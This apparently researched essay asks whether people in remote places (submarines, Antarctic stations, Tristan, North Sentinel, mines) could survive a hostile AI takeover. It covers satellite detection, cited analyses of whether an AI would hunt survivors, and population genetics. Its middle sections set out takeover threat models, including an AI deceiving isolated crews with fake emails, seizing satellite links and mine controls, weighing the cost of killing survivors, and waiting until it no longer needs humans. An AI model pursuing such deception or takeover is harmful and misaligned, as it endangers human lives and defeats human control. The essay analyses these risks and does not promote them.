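|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (Vantor) | 30 cm | Up to 15 times a day in some places | Cloud, darkness, trees |
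| Close-up radar (ICEYE, ESA) | 16 cm | Every 20 hours on average at the equator, more often towards the poles | Small area per image |
| Survey radar (NASA JPL) | Several metres | Twice every 12 days | Too coarse to show people |
| Heat (SatNews) | 3.5 m | Occasional with one satellite; up to 20 times a day planned | Cloud, trees |
| Fires (Muon Space) | A fire 5 m across | At least twice a day in fire-prone regions | Small cooking fires, trees |
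| Night lights | 742 m | Every night | Cloud, polar summer, aurora |
| Radio | A few kilometres | Several times a day | Works only while someone transmits |

A fire or lamp can register even if it is much smaller than a pixel. At an infrared wavelength of 4 micrometres, embers at about 530°C give off roughly 2,700 times as much radiation as the same area of ground at 17°C. If the embers cover an area a of a pixel with area A, the pixel's brightness rises by a factor of about

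1 + 2,700 a/A.

One square metre of embers would make a 3.5-metre pixel more than 200 times brighter. It would brighten a 375-metre pixel from an older fire sensor by only 2 per cent, which is easy to miss. A fire five metres across would brighten that larger pixel by nearly 50 per cent. Older satellites can therefore detect farmers burning a new clearing but not a household cooking fire.

### Whether anyone is still there

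In a single image, an abandoned station such as Russkaya, a Russian station on the coast of West Antarctica that closed in 1990, can look much like one where people still live.

Heat is better evidence. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that the HotSat-2 satellite recorded activity at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the government announced that the refinery was producing fuel again. A polar station is far cooler than a refinery, but its surroundings are much colder.

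Lights can also reveal these sites. Mt. Castle and Burcham, writing for the Colorado School of Mines, used night-light images to show that Antarctic bases had kept operating during the COVID-19 pandemic. NASA says researchers identified the remote Red Dog zinc mine in Alaska from its lights, but that the newer sensor often picks up the aurora and moonlight on snow. At the South Pole, the crew cover the windows in winter to protect the telescopes from stray light, so the station is dimmer than most.

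Stopping the station from giving off heat is much harder, because its generators run all winter. Water vapour from their exhaust freezes into a plume. Vehicles leave tracks in the snow, and the crew has to clear drifts from around the buildings. Images from a few different weeks would probably show whether the crew was alive.

A mine's pit, roads and heaps of waste rock remain visible for decades after the last worker leaves, so they are little evidence that anyone is there now. Trucks, lit camps and warm buildings are much better evidence. People underground are out of sight, but a working ventilation shaft blows out warm, damp air.

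Fields, boats and smoke would show that an island was inhabited. The roughly 45 hectares of potatoes that could feed Tristan's population would fill about 500 pixels in the free 30-metre-resolution images from the American Landsat satellites. Images taken in spring and autumn would show whether anyone had dug the plots, and the area under crops would give a rough idea of how many people they were feeding.

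Cloud would delay this sort of check but rarely prevent it. If an island were clear on only one day in ten, and each day's weather were independent, a satellite passing daily would have a 96 per cent chance of at least one clear view in a month. Bad weather tends to last for days, so the real wait could be longer.

### Penguins and seals as a test

Biologists have spent years using satellites to search for small, scattered groups of animals in the places where polar refuges would be. Their results are a useful test of how well such searches work, because the biologists publish what they missed.

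Emperor penguins breed on sea ice, where their droppings leave a brown stain much larger than the birds. Fretwell, in *Four unreported emperor penguin colonies discovered by satellite*, used images with 10-metre resolution and some sharper ones to bring the number of known colonies to 66. The smallest new colony had about 200 pairs and was barely visible. Earlier searches of the area had missed it, partly because the birds sheltered against ice cliffs until 2021, when a large iceberg broke away and forced them onto open ice. Another colony had about 5,000 pairs and was probably missed because it was so far from the coast.

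Satellites can't photograph the stain a penguin colony leaves on the ice in winter, when the sun doesn't rise. *Year-round movement of emperor penguin colonies observed from space* (Macdonald, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) used free 10-metre radar images instead. The researchers followed three colonies through eight winters, often locating them several times a week, and could sometimes see a colony of only 1,368 birds. They couldn't find one colony on rough ice, and lost another whenever it walked onto an ice shelf that reflected radar as brightly as the penguins did. They tracked the colonies by eye because their partly automated method raised too many false alarms.

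An earlier study, *Mapping the Abundance and Distribution of Adélie Penguins Using Landsat-7* (Lynch and Schwaller, 2014), measured such errors for Adélie penguins, which nest on rock, by running a guano-detecting program on images with 30-metre resolution. On the main part of the continent, a colony needed about 2,240 pairs to have an even chance of detection. On the Antarctic Peninsula, which has more bare soil and mixed-species colonies, it needed about 6,400 pairs. The 143 areas the program flagged on the Peninsula included only 16 confirmed colonies and 17 likely ones.

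Sharper images can show single animals. *Satellites, the All-Seeing Eyes in the Sky* found no difference on average between satellite and ground counts of elephant seals, even though the seals were dark shapes on a dark beach. Automatic counting is less reliable. According to *Predicting pack-ice seal occupancy of ice floes along the Western Antarctic Peninsula*, one program detects 64 per cent of seals on floating ice, and one in five of its detections is wrong. It may do better in good conditions, since an analyst who checked its results on eight clear images added only 321 seals to the 6,856 it had flagged.

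These results are discouraging for a group trying to stay hidden on open ice or a bare shore. Biologists using free images can find a few hundred penguins, even though penguins have no buildings or generators. Explorers who lived on seals left soot, blood and bones on the snow around their shelters, and these traces might show up as penguin guano does. But six men in a snow cave, like the Northern Party of 1912, would be much harder to find than a penguin colony unless someone already knew which bay to examine.

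### Villages that moved

The closest test involving people comes from the Amazon, where anthropologists use satellites to monitor isolated villages without contacting them. They usually already have a good idea of where to look. *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia* gives the exact locations of 28 communities, found by following up government reports and news of overflights.

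Walker and Hamilton (2019), in *Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages*, tried a more automatic search. They trained a program on 500 contacted villages and 25 uncontacted ones, using features such as the size of the clearings and the distance to the nearest electric light. It correctly classified all 25 uncontacted villages and 98 per cent of the contacted ones.

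That test involved telling two kinds of village apart, which is easier than finding a village in a forest. When the researchers searched the land within 100 kilometres of the known groups, landslides and fallen trees produced many false alarms. They discarded every clearing smaller than half a hectare, which left 20 candidates. They could get sharp images of eight, and three of those were villages. Only one appeared to be inhabited, and people had probably left the other two more than ten years earlier.

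Walker and Hamilton's best evidence about people who move away comes from the Moxihatëtëa, an isolated group of fewer than 100 Yanomami in northern Brazil. The group abandoned its village in late 2014, and for a year and a half nobody outside knew where it was. Then a satellite fire alert led the two researchers to the group. A photograph from May 2016 showed new gardens and a ring-shaped house with 17 sections, one more than before.

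The group had moved only 13 kilometres. Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023) report in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* that it moved another 12 kilometres in 2020 and that they found it again. But the fire alert had been a matter of luck, because satellites recorded no fires at three of the group's four sites since 2000, and ten at the other.

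Researchers have lost track of smaller groups in satellite images. One village in Peru, probably with fewer than 50 people, cleared an average of 1.3 hectares a year from 2006 to 2015. After 2017, Walker and colleagues could find no new clearings or fires. The people may have died, joined another group or changed how they lived. The Mashco Piro, who probably number several hundred, have no gardens and keep moving. Walker and colleagues call them "nearly impossible to track" by satellite.

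### The smallest group that would show

These cases suggest that the way people live matters more than how many of them there are.

If an adversary already knows which cove or valley to examine, a sharp photograph could reveal one hut, tent or boat, and therefore a single household. Searching a whole region with coarser images requires a larger sign, such as cleared forest. If fewer than 50 people in the Peruvian village cleared 1.3 hectares a year, then at the same rate fewer than 19 people would clear the half-hectare that Walker and Hamilton used as their cut-off. A group of farmers who clear forest would therefore become detectable at about 20 people.

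On a treeless island the number could be even lower. By the earlier estimate, half a hectare of potatoes feeds only two or three people, so even a family's plot might be large enough to detect. However, landslips and bare ground would cause false alarms. Several hundred people who hunt and gather under trees might go undetected.

Trees are the best natural cover because they hide paths, huts and small fires from cameras. Thatched roofs blend into a forest, while metal ones reflect sunlight and radar. Caves hide people and their fires. Night-light sensors cannot detect groups that have no electric light, and groups that move often may be gone before anyone examines the image. Most of these protections come from a whole way of life, which the staff of a station or mine could not adopt in a crisis.

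The South Pole station and North Sentinel are at opposite ends of this range. At its normal load, the station burns about 186 litres of fuel an hour, releasing nearly 1.9 megawatts of heat, or 46 kilowatts for each of 40 people. Even if they all moved into the emergency wing and cut the load to 170 kilowatts, they would still release about 12 kilowatts each into air that can be colder than −60°C, and they would freeze without heating.

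On North Sentinel, 100 people with ten cooking fires might release 50 kilowatts of heat for a few hours a day, in warm air and under a thick canopy. A satellite can photograph the whole island in one pass, but the image may show very few of the people.

Turchin and Green's tropical islanders escape a robot army because the machines never notice them. This is plausible for drones that rely on their own cameras, but much less so for an AI that can read satellite images and old census reports, which would already show that the island is inhabited. Turchin and Green's suggestion that remote islands could be beyond the reach of short-range drones is more convincing.

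They also estimate that the world has around a million islands. People could move from one to another, but an adversary could search them all by satellite. If each island needed one photograph covering 100 square kilometres, Vantor's satellites could photograph them all in 29 days. Cloud would slow this down, and software would have to distinguish people from rocks and seals, but the adversary could do it without sending anything to the islands.

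An adversary searching for refuges could send aircraft for a closer look. *Uncovering Hidden Predators* describes a test on South Georgia in which a drone's colour images missed 8 of 28 fur seals in tall grass, while its heat camera detected all of them. The heat camera made more mistakes on the beach, where it missed some wet seals, merged mothers with their pups, and picked up warm patches where seals had been lying. Forest would block far more heat than grass does, but a drone can return many times.

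Islanders who farmed could outlast the satellites watching them if the adversary could not launch replacements. European Space Imaging gives the newest Vantor satellites a life of around ten years, which is longer than the food at any polar station would last. An adversary that could build and launch satellites could replace them as they failed. ICEYE alone already makes 50 a year and aims for 100.

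### The satellite link

Most stations, mines and islands can also be located from their own communications. No undersea cable reaches Antarctica, Tristan or Pitcairn, so their internet comes by satellite. The American programme began testing a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, at McMurdo in 2022. Even some Amazon villages now have Starlink, including those of the Marubo people in Brazil, though the Sentinelese have no terminal.

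A satellite network needs each terminal's rough location to aim a signal at it. An AI that controlled the network would therefore have a list of remote places with people in them, including camps too new or too small to be on any map. It could estimate from the amount of traffic how many people were there and when they slept. Unless the messages were securely encrypted, it could also read about their food, illnesses and plans to leave.

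The link could do more harm in mines, where it may control machinery. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains in north-western Australia from a centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. An adversary that took over such a system could stop the trucks, and perhaps the pumps and fans at mines that control them remotely.

Losing the connection wouldn't kill anyone straight away. A polar crew would still have their generators and food, but they could no longer consult a hospital or ask an engineer how to repair a pump. Tristan's people lived without a link like this for most of their history.

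False reassurance could be more dangerous than silence. The adversary could send the South Pole crew fake but ordinary-looking emails from head office, with invented news and a date for the first flight of spring. If the crew believed them, they might not start saving fuel until that flight failed to arrive.

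## Whether a hostile AI would look for survivors

A hostile AI might know where Tristan da Cunha is and still never send anything there. Some researchers think remote people would be too much trouble to kill. Others expect an AI to kill them anyway, or to make their homes uninhabitable without looking for them. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so these researchers are arguing about motives that may never exist. Much also depends on how powerful the AI is and how long it has been in control.

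### The argument from cost

The hope that Turchin and Green hold out, that an AI would find small, remote groups too expensive to hunt, rests on four assumptions:

1. The people could do the AI no serious harm.
2. The AI would kill them only to prevent such harm.
3. Killing them would cost more than the danger they posed.
4. None of this would change later.

The point about cost comes down to a simple comparison. Let p be the chance that the survivors ever do serious damage, L the size of that damage, and C the cost of finding and killing them. The hunt is worthwhile when

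pL > C.

For islanders, p is very small. But an AI that had taken over the world would have an enormous amount to lose, and C might be even smaller than p. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that an AI that delayed its whole industrial expansion by up to a year would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. One voyage to Kerguelen would use far less than that. If the people there had a one-in-a-million chance of ever destroying a thousandth of those resources, pL would be one billionth, and the voyage would be worth making.

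The AI has more reason not to search while it is still fighting for control, because a ship sent to Kerguelen can't be used in the war. If doing without that ship lowered the AI's chance of winning by one in 100,000, the voyage would do the AI 10,000 times more harm than good. This trade-off therefore protects remote people well during a takeover but very little afterwards.

### Forecasters and RAND

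In 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 and tried to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 2.1 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among AI experts.

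The institute found that the difficulty of killing everyone was a main source of disagreement. A participant quoted in AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* thought this difficulty was perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI. Forecasters pointed to the large populations in remote and harsh places, whom an AI might leave alone because they posed no threat.

The medians suggest that the two groups disagreed even more about whether a catastrophe would happen at all. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a crude estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about one in five for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. The forecasts are four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so they are a better guide to how people reason about the risk than to its size.

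The tournament also counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The submarine crews at sea, the Antarctic winterers and the people of Tristan, Pitcairn, Kerguelen and North Sentinel add up to about 3,500, so if only they survived, it would still have counted as extinction. One large mining camp could raise the total above the threshold.

In a 2025 report, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, tried to describe a way in which AI could definitely threaten humanity with extinction. They began by assuming that they would fail because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They considered nuclear war, disease and deliberate warming of the planet. They thought nuclear war would leave survivors, but they couldn't rule out extinction by either of the others. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarised it in *Could AI Really Kill Off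 Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

Vermeer calls isolated communities the key limitation on using disease to wipe out humanity. Many people would cut themselves off once they knew what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion that this would take "follow-up actions" against the surviving groups.

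RAND concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the necessary physical systems, could persuade or deceive people into helping, and could keep running after its human maintainers were gone.

RAND's work is useful evidence that killing everyone is hard, but it is less reassuring for people in remote places than it seems. The team asked whether an AI could cause extinction and deliberately left aside whether it would try. An AI that wanted extinction would have a strong reason to search places like Kerguelen, however little threat the people there posed, because it would not reach its goal while any isolated group survived.

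### Control first, survivors later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had chosen the wrong starting point for its analysis. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million people.

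An AI could likewise take control by defeating or deceiving a small number of people, and the Observatory argues that it could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. This weakens RAND's case considerably, because an AI with no rivals doesn't have to reach every island in the first month. A polar station with four years of fuel could outlast a short war, but such an AI could wait until the fuel ran out.

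After the bombing of Rotterdam led the Dutch to surrender, the Germans did not kill the rest of the population to secure the country. An AI that could get what it wanted through surrender might not need to kill most people either, though it might later want to.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast with two endings, is the best-known story in which an AI kills the survivors. In the ending where companies and governments keep racing, the AI systems of the United States and China secretly make a deal and merge into one. The merged AI spends months building factories and solar panels around people, including on the ice caps, until people become too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it kills most of humanity, and drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

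*AI 2027* gives the survivors half a sentence and does not explain how the drones find a submarine or why the AI bothers with one. It vividly states a common view more than it argues for it. The earlier part of the story matters more for refuges. The AI waits unusually long before it attacks because it wants to be sure of winning, and by then it has been producing at least a million robots a month for more than a year. An AI that chose its moment this carefully would probably also wait until hunting survivors took few resources.

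Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a criticism of the scenario in July 2025. He accepted its fast AI progress for the sake of argument but doubted that the AI could kill nearly everyone so cleanly. He argued that defences would improve too. If the strongest AI could cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could protect people's buildings by then.

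Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, admitted that real events would probably be messier than the story, which he and his co-writers had kept simple and short. But he expected power to be so concentrated by then that no friendly AI would be close enough to the lead to help. He also distinguished surviving the first attack from winning the war, since a country with excellent defences would still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

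Buterin's defences would not protect most of the people considered here, since nobody is going to give the winter crew at the South Pole, for example, a friendly AI. But a messy war would help them indirectly by keeping the hostile AI busy. Kokotajlo has the stronger argument about who would win, but the concession that the war could be messy still matters for refuges, because distant people are least worth attacking during a long war.

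### Losing the habitat without a hunt

Remote people could also die without the AI deciding anything about them. AISafety.info compares a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to a technological civilisation that keeps growing until it runs short of matter and energy. Such an AI might cover the land with power stations and data centres, heat the planet with its waste heat, or take the planet apart for materials. It would be unlikely to keep the Earth at a temperature suitable for growing crops.

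This differs from RAND's finding that extinction would have to be deliberate. RAND studied three ways of killing people, and unlimited industrial growth was not one of them.

Waste heat shows how quickly the problem could arise. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is only 0.04 watts per square metre. Suppose an AI's industry reached the same size and then kept doubling, and that each extra watt per square metre eventually warmed the planet by 0.8°C, a typical estimate for other causes of warming:

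| Doublings | Energy use | Extra heat per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.03°C |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 2.5 W | 2°C |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 10 W | 8°C |
| 9 | 10,240 TW | 20 W | 16°C |

*AI 2027* assumes that a fully automated economy would double in about a year. At that rate, industry would reach the scale of the last row in less than a decade, rather than the 180 years it would take at the present economy's pace of one doubling every 20 years or so.

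The calculation is rough. The oceans would delay the warming by decades, and solar panels on the ground would add less heat than nuclear power, because much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway. An AI might also move its industry into space. But the table shows why islanders the AI ignored could be safe for years or decades rather than centuries.

Heat would also change which places were best. Turchin and Green point out that on a very hot Earth, people in the humid tropics could no longer cool themselves by sweating, while mountainous islands near the poles might remain habitable. They were considering a temporary hot spell, after which the survivors could spread out again, but heat from a growing industry would continue for as long as the industry did.

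### Small reasons to spare people

Greenblatt agrees that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone. He differs from AISafety.info on how likely an AI is to have no such reason. If sparing humanity takes less than a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI would do it even if it cared only a tiny amount about keeping people alive.

That small motive could come from training, if the AI picked up some concern for people along with its other goals. It could also come from trade. For example, the AI might expect to meet aliens, some of whom might reward it for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance of at least a small motive to spare people.

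He also gives reasons why a small motive might not be enough. The AI could be impatient, so that even a month's delay seemed expensive. Several AIs could be locked in an industrial race that punished whichever one slowed down. Or the AI might simply never get round to it, as people and organisations often neglect things they care about only slightly. He gives these problems about a 20 per cent chance, which leaves

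0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient.

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be 25 per cent. He attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, about 5 to the violence of the takeover, and about 4 to an active wish to kill people or to alter them against their will. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

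The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that an AI would care about people at least a little. A reader who replied to the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the chance that a small motive would save people falls from 68 to 12 per cent. The reader's main objection was that training an AI to care about people in the right way is very difficult, and that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover too.

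There is also a case against expecting so many outcomes in which a large share of humanity dies and the rest live on. People who saw their world being destroyed would fight back, and the AI would either lose or have a strong reason to kill those who remained. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they collapse, and then many people can die quickly. An AI whose power was growing fast might soon have far more than it needed to kill everyone. On this view, a takeover would probably end with either relatively few deaths or no survivors.

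Refuges would matter only if an AI killed nearly everyone and then broke down or stopped killing. If it killed few people, humanity would survive without the submarine crews and islanders, and if it killed everyone, they would be dead too. Even in Greenblatt's cases between these two, billions of people might be alive elsewhere.

Even an AI with a small motive to spare humanity might not preserve these refuges. Greenblatt notes that it could boil the oceans while keeping people alive in a shelter. It might fill that shelter with people from the nearest city, since it would have no particular reason to bring 40 people from Pitcairn.

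### What each setting would mean to an enemy

The crew of a missile submarine are the clearest exception to the idea that remote people are harmless. An Ohio-class boat typically carries about 90 nuclear warheads, enough to destroy many of the power stations, chip factories and data centres that an AI might depend on. In the comparison above, both p and L would be large, so an AI would want to deal with the submarines early, even if that took a lot of resources.

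The danger a surviving submarine poses to a hostile AI depends on its navy. American crews reportedly need a code from outside the boat before they can launch their missiles, so a boat that had lost contact with its government might be unable to fire. British crews can launch without one. An AI that understood these arrangements might see the single British boat at sea as a greater threat than several American ones.

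Early on, while it was still vulnerable, an AI would be safer keeping the usual broadcasts going and letting a submarine's crew come home as planned than hunting the submarine. A failed attack might convince the captain that a war had started. An average American crew has less than two months of normal meals left, so the AI would not have to wait long.

The missiles could conceivably protect the crew. If the AI depended on a few large sites, a captain who knew where they were could threaten to destroy them unless it left some group of people alone. But the captain would have to know who the enemy was, send a message without revealing the boat's position, and trust the reply. The crew could also keep up the threat only until their food ran out. If they landed on an island, they might draw the AI's attention to it, since the AI would have good reason to find out what had happened to the warheads.

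An unarmed polar station would be among the last places worth attacking during a takeover. Its long-term survival would depend on whether the AI had a use for the ice. Cold air is useful for cooling computers, and the factories on the ice caps in *AI 2027* would leave little room for a station.

Turchin and Green think a scientific base such as Kerguelen's would not be a military target. That is probably right for a war between countries. They are more cautious about fortifying an island, which might keep out looters and stray drones but could also make it a target.

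Tristan and Pitcairn are just as harmless as the stations, and they occupy very little land. Their people might be left alone for longer than anyone else who lives in a known place. The people of North Sentinel might be safer still, because they have no modern technology that could threaten an AI. An AI that collected information might still take an interest in them, because no outsider speaks their language. The AI in *AI 2027*, for example, scans its victims' brains for later study.

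A hostile AI would have more reason to attack New Zealand than a small island, and more still if New Zealand recovered as Turchin and Green hope. They imagine a large island keeping its universities and armed forces and eventually becoming the main centre of power on Earth, which an AI would be unlikely to allow.

An AI that wanted a mine's metal and machinery would probably take over the site whether or not it cared about the people living there, so miners could lose their refuge even if they posed no threat.

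### Safe until they rebuild

An AI might leave remote populations alone if it considered them harmless, but AISafety.info says this would hold only as long as they didn't begin to rebuild civilisation. A refuge is meant to let humanity recover, and that recovery would give the AI a reason to attack.

Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, thought a superintelligence wouldn't care about people who stayed hidden in a bunker for decades. He argued that as soon as they tried to do anything important, they would reveal themselves and be attacked. He saw no way for them to win, because they could never build a stronger economy than the AI's without being noticed.

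Some kinds of rebuilding would be more likely to provoke a hostile AI than others. A village that grew potatoes, built sailing boats and taught its children to read would be no more dangerous to it than Tikopia was to anyone for 3,000 years. Power stations, radio networks and large-scale metalworking would look more threatening. Survivors might therefore spread to other islands and live for generations, but only if they gave up the kind of technology that could threaten the AI.

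The survivors could also misjudge the limit, because nobody would have told them where it was. The AI's judgement could change even if they did nothing. If satellites made it easy to watch a village, the AI might only watch for a while, but it might also decide that killing the villagers was simpler than continuing to watch them.

Survivors could not hope to catch up with the AI through population growth. Even at 2 per cent a year, which is fast for a human population, their numbers would take 35 years to double. An AI economy that doubled every year would by then have doubled 35 times, or run out of room to grow.

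All of this assumes that the AI is strong and stays strong. People would pose a greater threat to a weak AI, and Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs might kill a larger share of humanity because they would find it harder to take and keep power. But the main threats would come from armies, governments and cities, so an AI struggling to hold North America would be unwise to divert ships and aircraft to Tristan da Cunha.

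The survivors would have their best chance if the AI attacked before it could manage without people. The Sociable quotes RAND's view that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI depends on now "would almost certainly shut down". Many data centres have only a few days of fuel for their backup generators, and the power grid needs constant repair. Without robots to do this work, the AI might stop functioning within weeks, before even a submarine crew ran out of food. The survivors could then rebuild without being punished for it, and the dilemma would disappear. However, a capable AI would see this danger and have a strong reason to wait until it no longer needed people.

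A hostile AI might keep human workers at first. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might avoid killing people so as not to lose human allies during a transitional period. Submariners who could run a reactor would be valuable to it, as would miners and the mechanics at a polar station, so it might try to recruit isolated people instead of killing them. Islanders with gardens and fishing boats would have less to offer it, unless workers began escaping to join them.

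Something similar happened in Jamaica, where the Maroons, people who had escaped from slavery and their descendants, lived in the mountains. The British colony depended on enslaved workers, and the Maroon settlements gave those workers somewhere to flee. After about ten years of fighting, the British had not defeated the Maroons, and in 1739 and 1740 they signed treaties that recognised the Maroons' freedom and land. In return, the Maroons agreed to hand over people who escaped from slavery in future.

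A hidden group can therefore survive beside a stronger power that still needs workers and can't sustain the fighting. But the peace did not last for the Maroons of Trelawny Town. They went to war with the British again in 1795, and the following year the British deported more than 500 of them to Nova Scotia. They had kept their freedom for more than half a century, but British power grew far more slowly in that time than an AI's power might grow.

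## Whether the survivors could become a lasting population

People who escaped a hostile AI and had enough to eat could still die out within a few generations. An average American missile submarine crew has only about eight women, and polar stations have almost no children. A small village can also lose a skill when the few people who know it die. Inbreeding would do harm too, but probably less than the shortage of women and children.

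### Why small groups lose genes

Each parent passes on a random half of their genes to each child. In a small group, a rare gene variant can disappear because the two or three people who carry it happen not to pass it on. After a few generations, most possible partners are relatives, so more children inherit the same harmful variant from both parents. Biologists call the resulting loss of health and fertility inbreeding depression.

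Nearly everyone on Tristan da Cunha descends from about 15 people who settled there in the nineteenth century. A few of those settlers apparently had asthma, and in the 1990s researchers found signs of it in around half the islanders. Even so, the community has lasted two centuries.

Geneticists measure this risk with the effective population size, N<sub>e</sub>. It is the size of an idealised population, in which every adult has the same chance of becoming a parent, that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one. The share of variety left after t generations is

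(1 − 1/(2N<sub>e</sub>))^t.

Rapid growth can make up for a small founding group by limiting the loss of genetic variety. A group with an effective size of 30 that never grew would lose about 15 per cent of its variety in ten generations. If its effective size doubled every generation, it would lose only about 3 per cent in total.

### The 50/500 rule

In 1980 the biologists Ian Franklin and Michael Soulé proposed that an effective population size of 50 would prevent inbreeding depression in the short term. Franklin added that 500 would preserve a species' ability to evolve, because at that size mutation adds genetic variation as fast as chance removes it.

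Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, argue that both numbers, 50 and 500, are too low. The figure of 50 came from animal breeders' opinions and a few studies of domestic and laboratory animals, which live in easier conditions than wild ones. They calculate that five generations at an effective size of 50 would cut a wild population's fitness (its success at surviving and reproducing) by 26 per cent. They recommend an effective size of at least 100 for the short term and 1,000 for the long term. Franklin and others defended the original numbers, and Frankham and colleagues rejected that defence in a letter, *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000*.

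In wild species, the effective population size is usually a tenth to a fifth of the number of adults. At that ratio, reaching even the lower threshold of 100 would take 500 to 1,000 adults, more than any submarine, polar station or small island in this comparison has in winter.

But the rule is for wild animals and plants, and people seem to cope better with inbreeding. After six or seven generations at an effective size of 50, the average person would be about as inbred as a child of first cousins. Turchin and Green cite studies in which marriages between first cousins raised the rate of birth defects to between 1.3 and 1.6 times the usual 3 per cent. They also report that repeated marriage between relatives doubled infant mortality in Pakistan, which they consider bad but survivable. The harm might be greater without hospitals. Frankham and colleagues themselves say that populations below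 1,000 are not doomed in the short or medium term.

### What earlier migrations show

Several writers on refuges say that about 70 people founded the population of the Americas. The number comes from Hey (2005). *On the Number of New World Founders* compared nine stretches of DNA from people in Asia and speakers of Amerind languages in the Americas, and estimated the size of the founding group from the differences.

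Hey's figure of 70 is an effective size, but Hanson treats it as a headcount, as do Turchin and Green. If the effective size was a third of the total, a common assumption for humans, there were about 210 founders. Turchin and Green use the figure of 70 to argue that one crew of 155 could be enough, but 155 is fewer than 210.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018), in *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?*, put the effective number near 250 but could not rule out 4,000. *A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* gives 1,000 to 5,400 after reanalysing Hey's data with more DNA and different assumptions about later migration from Asia.

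The figure of 70 for Polynesia has a similar problem. In 1998 Rosalind Murray-McIntosh and colleagues estimated that New Zealand's first settlers included about 70 women, which implies more than 70 people in total. A later calculation with more DNA and a more realistic growth curve raised the estimate to about 190 women.

Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity*, reached a similar number without using DNA. They ran thousands of simulations and kept those that best matched dated archaeological sites and the Māori population in 1769. The best matches began with about 500 people. But they tested only founding groups of 200 to 600, so they could not have shown that 100 would have been enough.

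All this evidence comes from migrations that succeeded. Henderson Island may have had just as many early settlers, but they left no known descendants for geneticists to study.

### Simulated space colonies

Researchers who plan space colonies have asked the same question, and their answers differ by a factor of about 400:

| Study | People needed | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi, 2018 | 98 | Survive a 6,300-year voyage under strict breeding rules |
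| Salotti, 2020 | 110 | Do all the work needed to survive on Mars |
| Smith, 2014 | 14,000–44,000 | Stay genetically healthy for five generations, despite a disaster |

Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a crew whose managers checked the population every year, limited births and barred relatives from having children together. When the crew started with 25 couples instead of 49, about half the simulated voyages ended in extinction. Jean-Marc Salotti left genetics aside and compared the hours of work a colony needs with the hours its people have available. A larger colony does better because people can share tools and buildings.

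Cameron Smith preferred a total of 40,000 people to give a much larger safety margin, partly because he expected at least one catastrophe to kill many of the travellers.

A hundred people might therefore be enough if they were healthy, cooperative and lucky, but it would take thousands to be confident that the group would recover from an epidemic or a failed harvest. The survivors of an AI takeover would be more like Smith's unlucky travellers than a carefully managed starship crew.

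### Eight women in a crew of 155

When a group has unequal numbers of men and women, its effective size is roughly

N<sub>e</sub> = 4 × men × women ÷ (men + women).

Around 600 women served in American submarine crews in the mid-2020s, roughly one crew member in 20. At that share, a crew of 155 would include eight women and have an effective population size of 30. The U.S. Navy has aimed for women to make up about a fifth of the enlisted sailors on boats with mixed enlisted crews. A crew of 155 with 31 women would have an effective population size of 99.

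Women make up about a third of the American Antarctic programme. The table assumes that share at both stations, although it varies from one winter to the next:

| Group | Women | Effective size | Effective size with one partner each | Children, at six per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average submarine crew of 155 | 8 | 30 | 16 | 48 |
| Mixed submarine crew of 155 | 31 | 99 | 62 | 186 |
| Crew of 155, half of them women | 77 | 155 | 154 | 462 |
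| South Pole, 40 winterers | 13 | 35 | 26 | 78 |
| McMurdo, 180 winterers | 60 | 160 | 120 | 360 |

The formula assumes that any man could father any child. With eight women and 147 men, most women would need to have children with several men, and they might reasonably refuse. If each woman had only one partner, the effective size would fall to 16.

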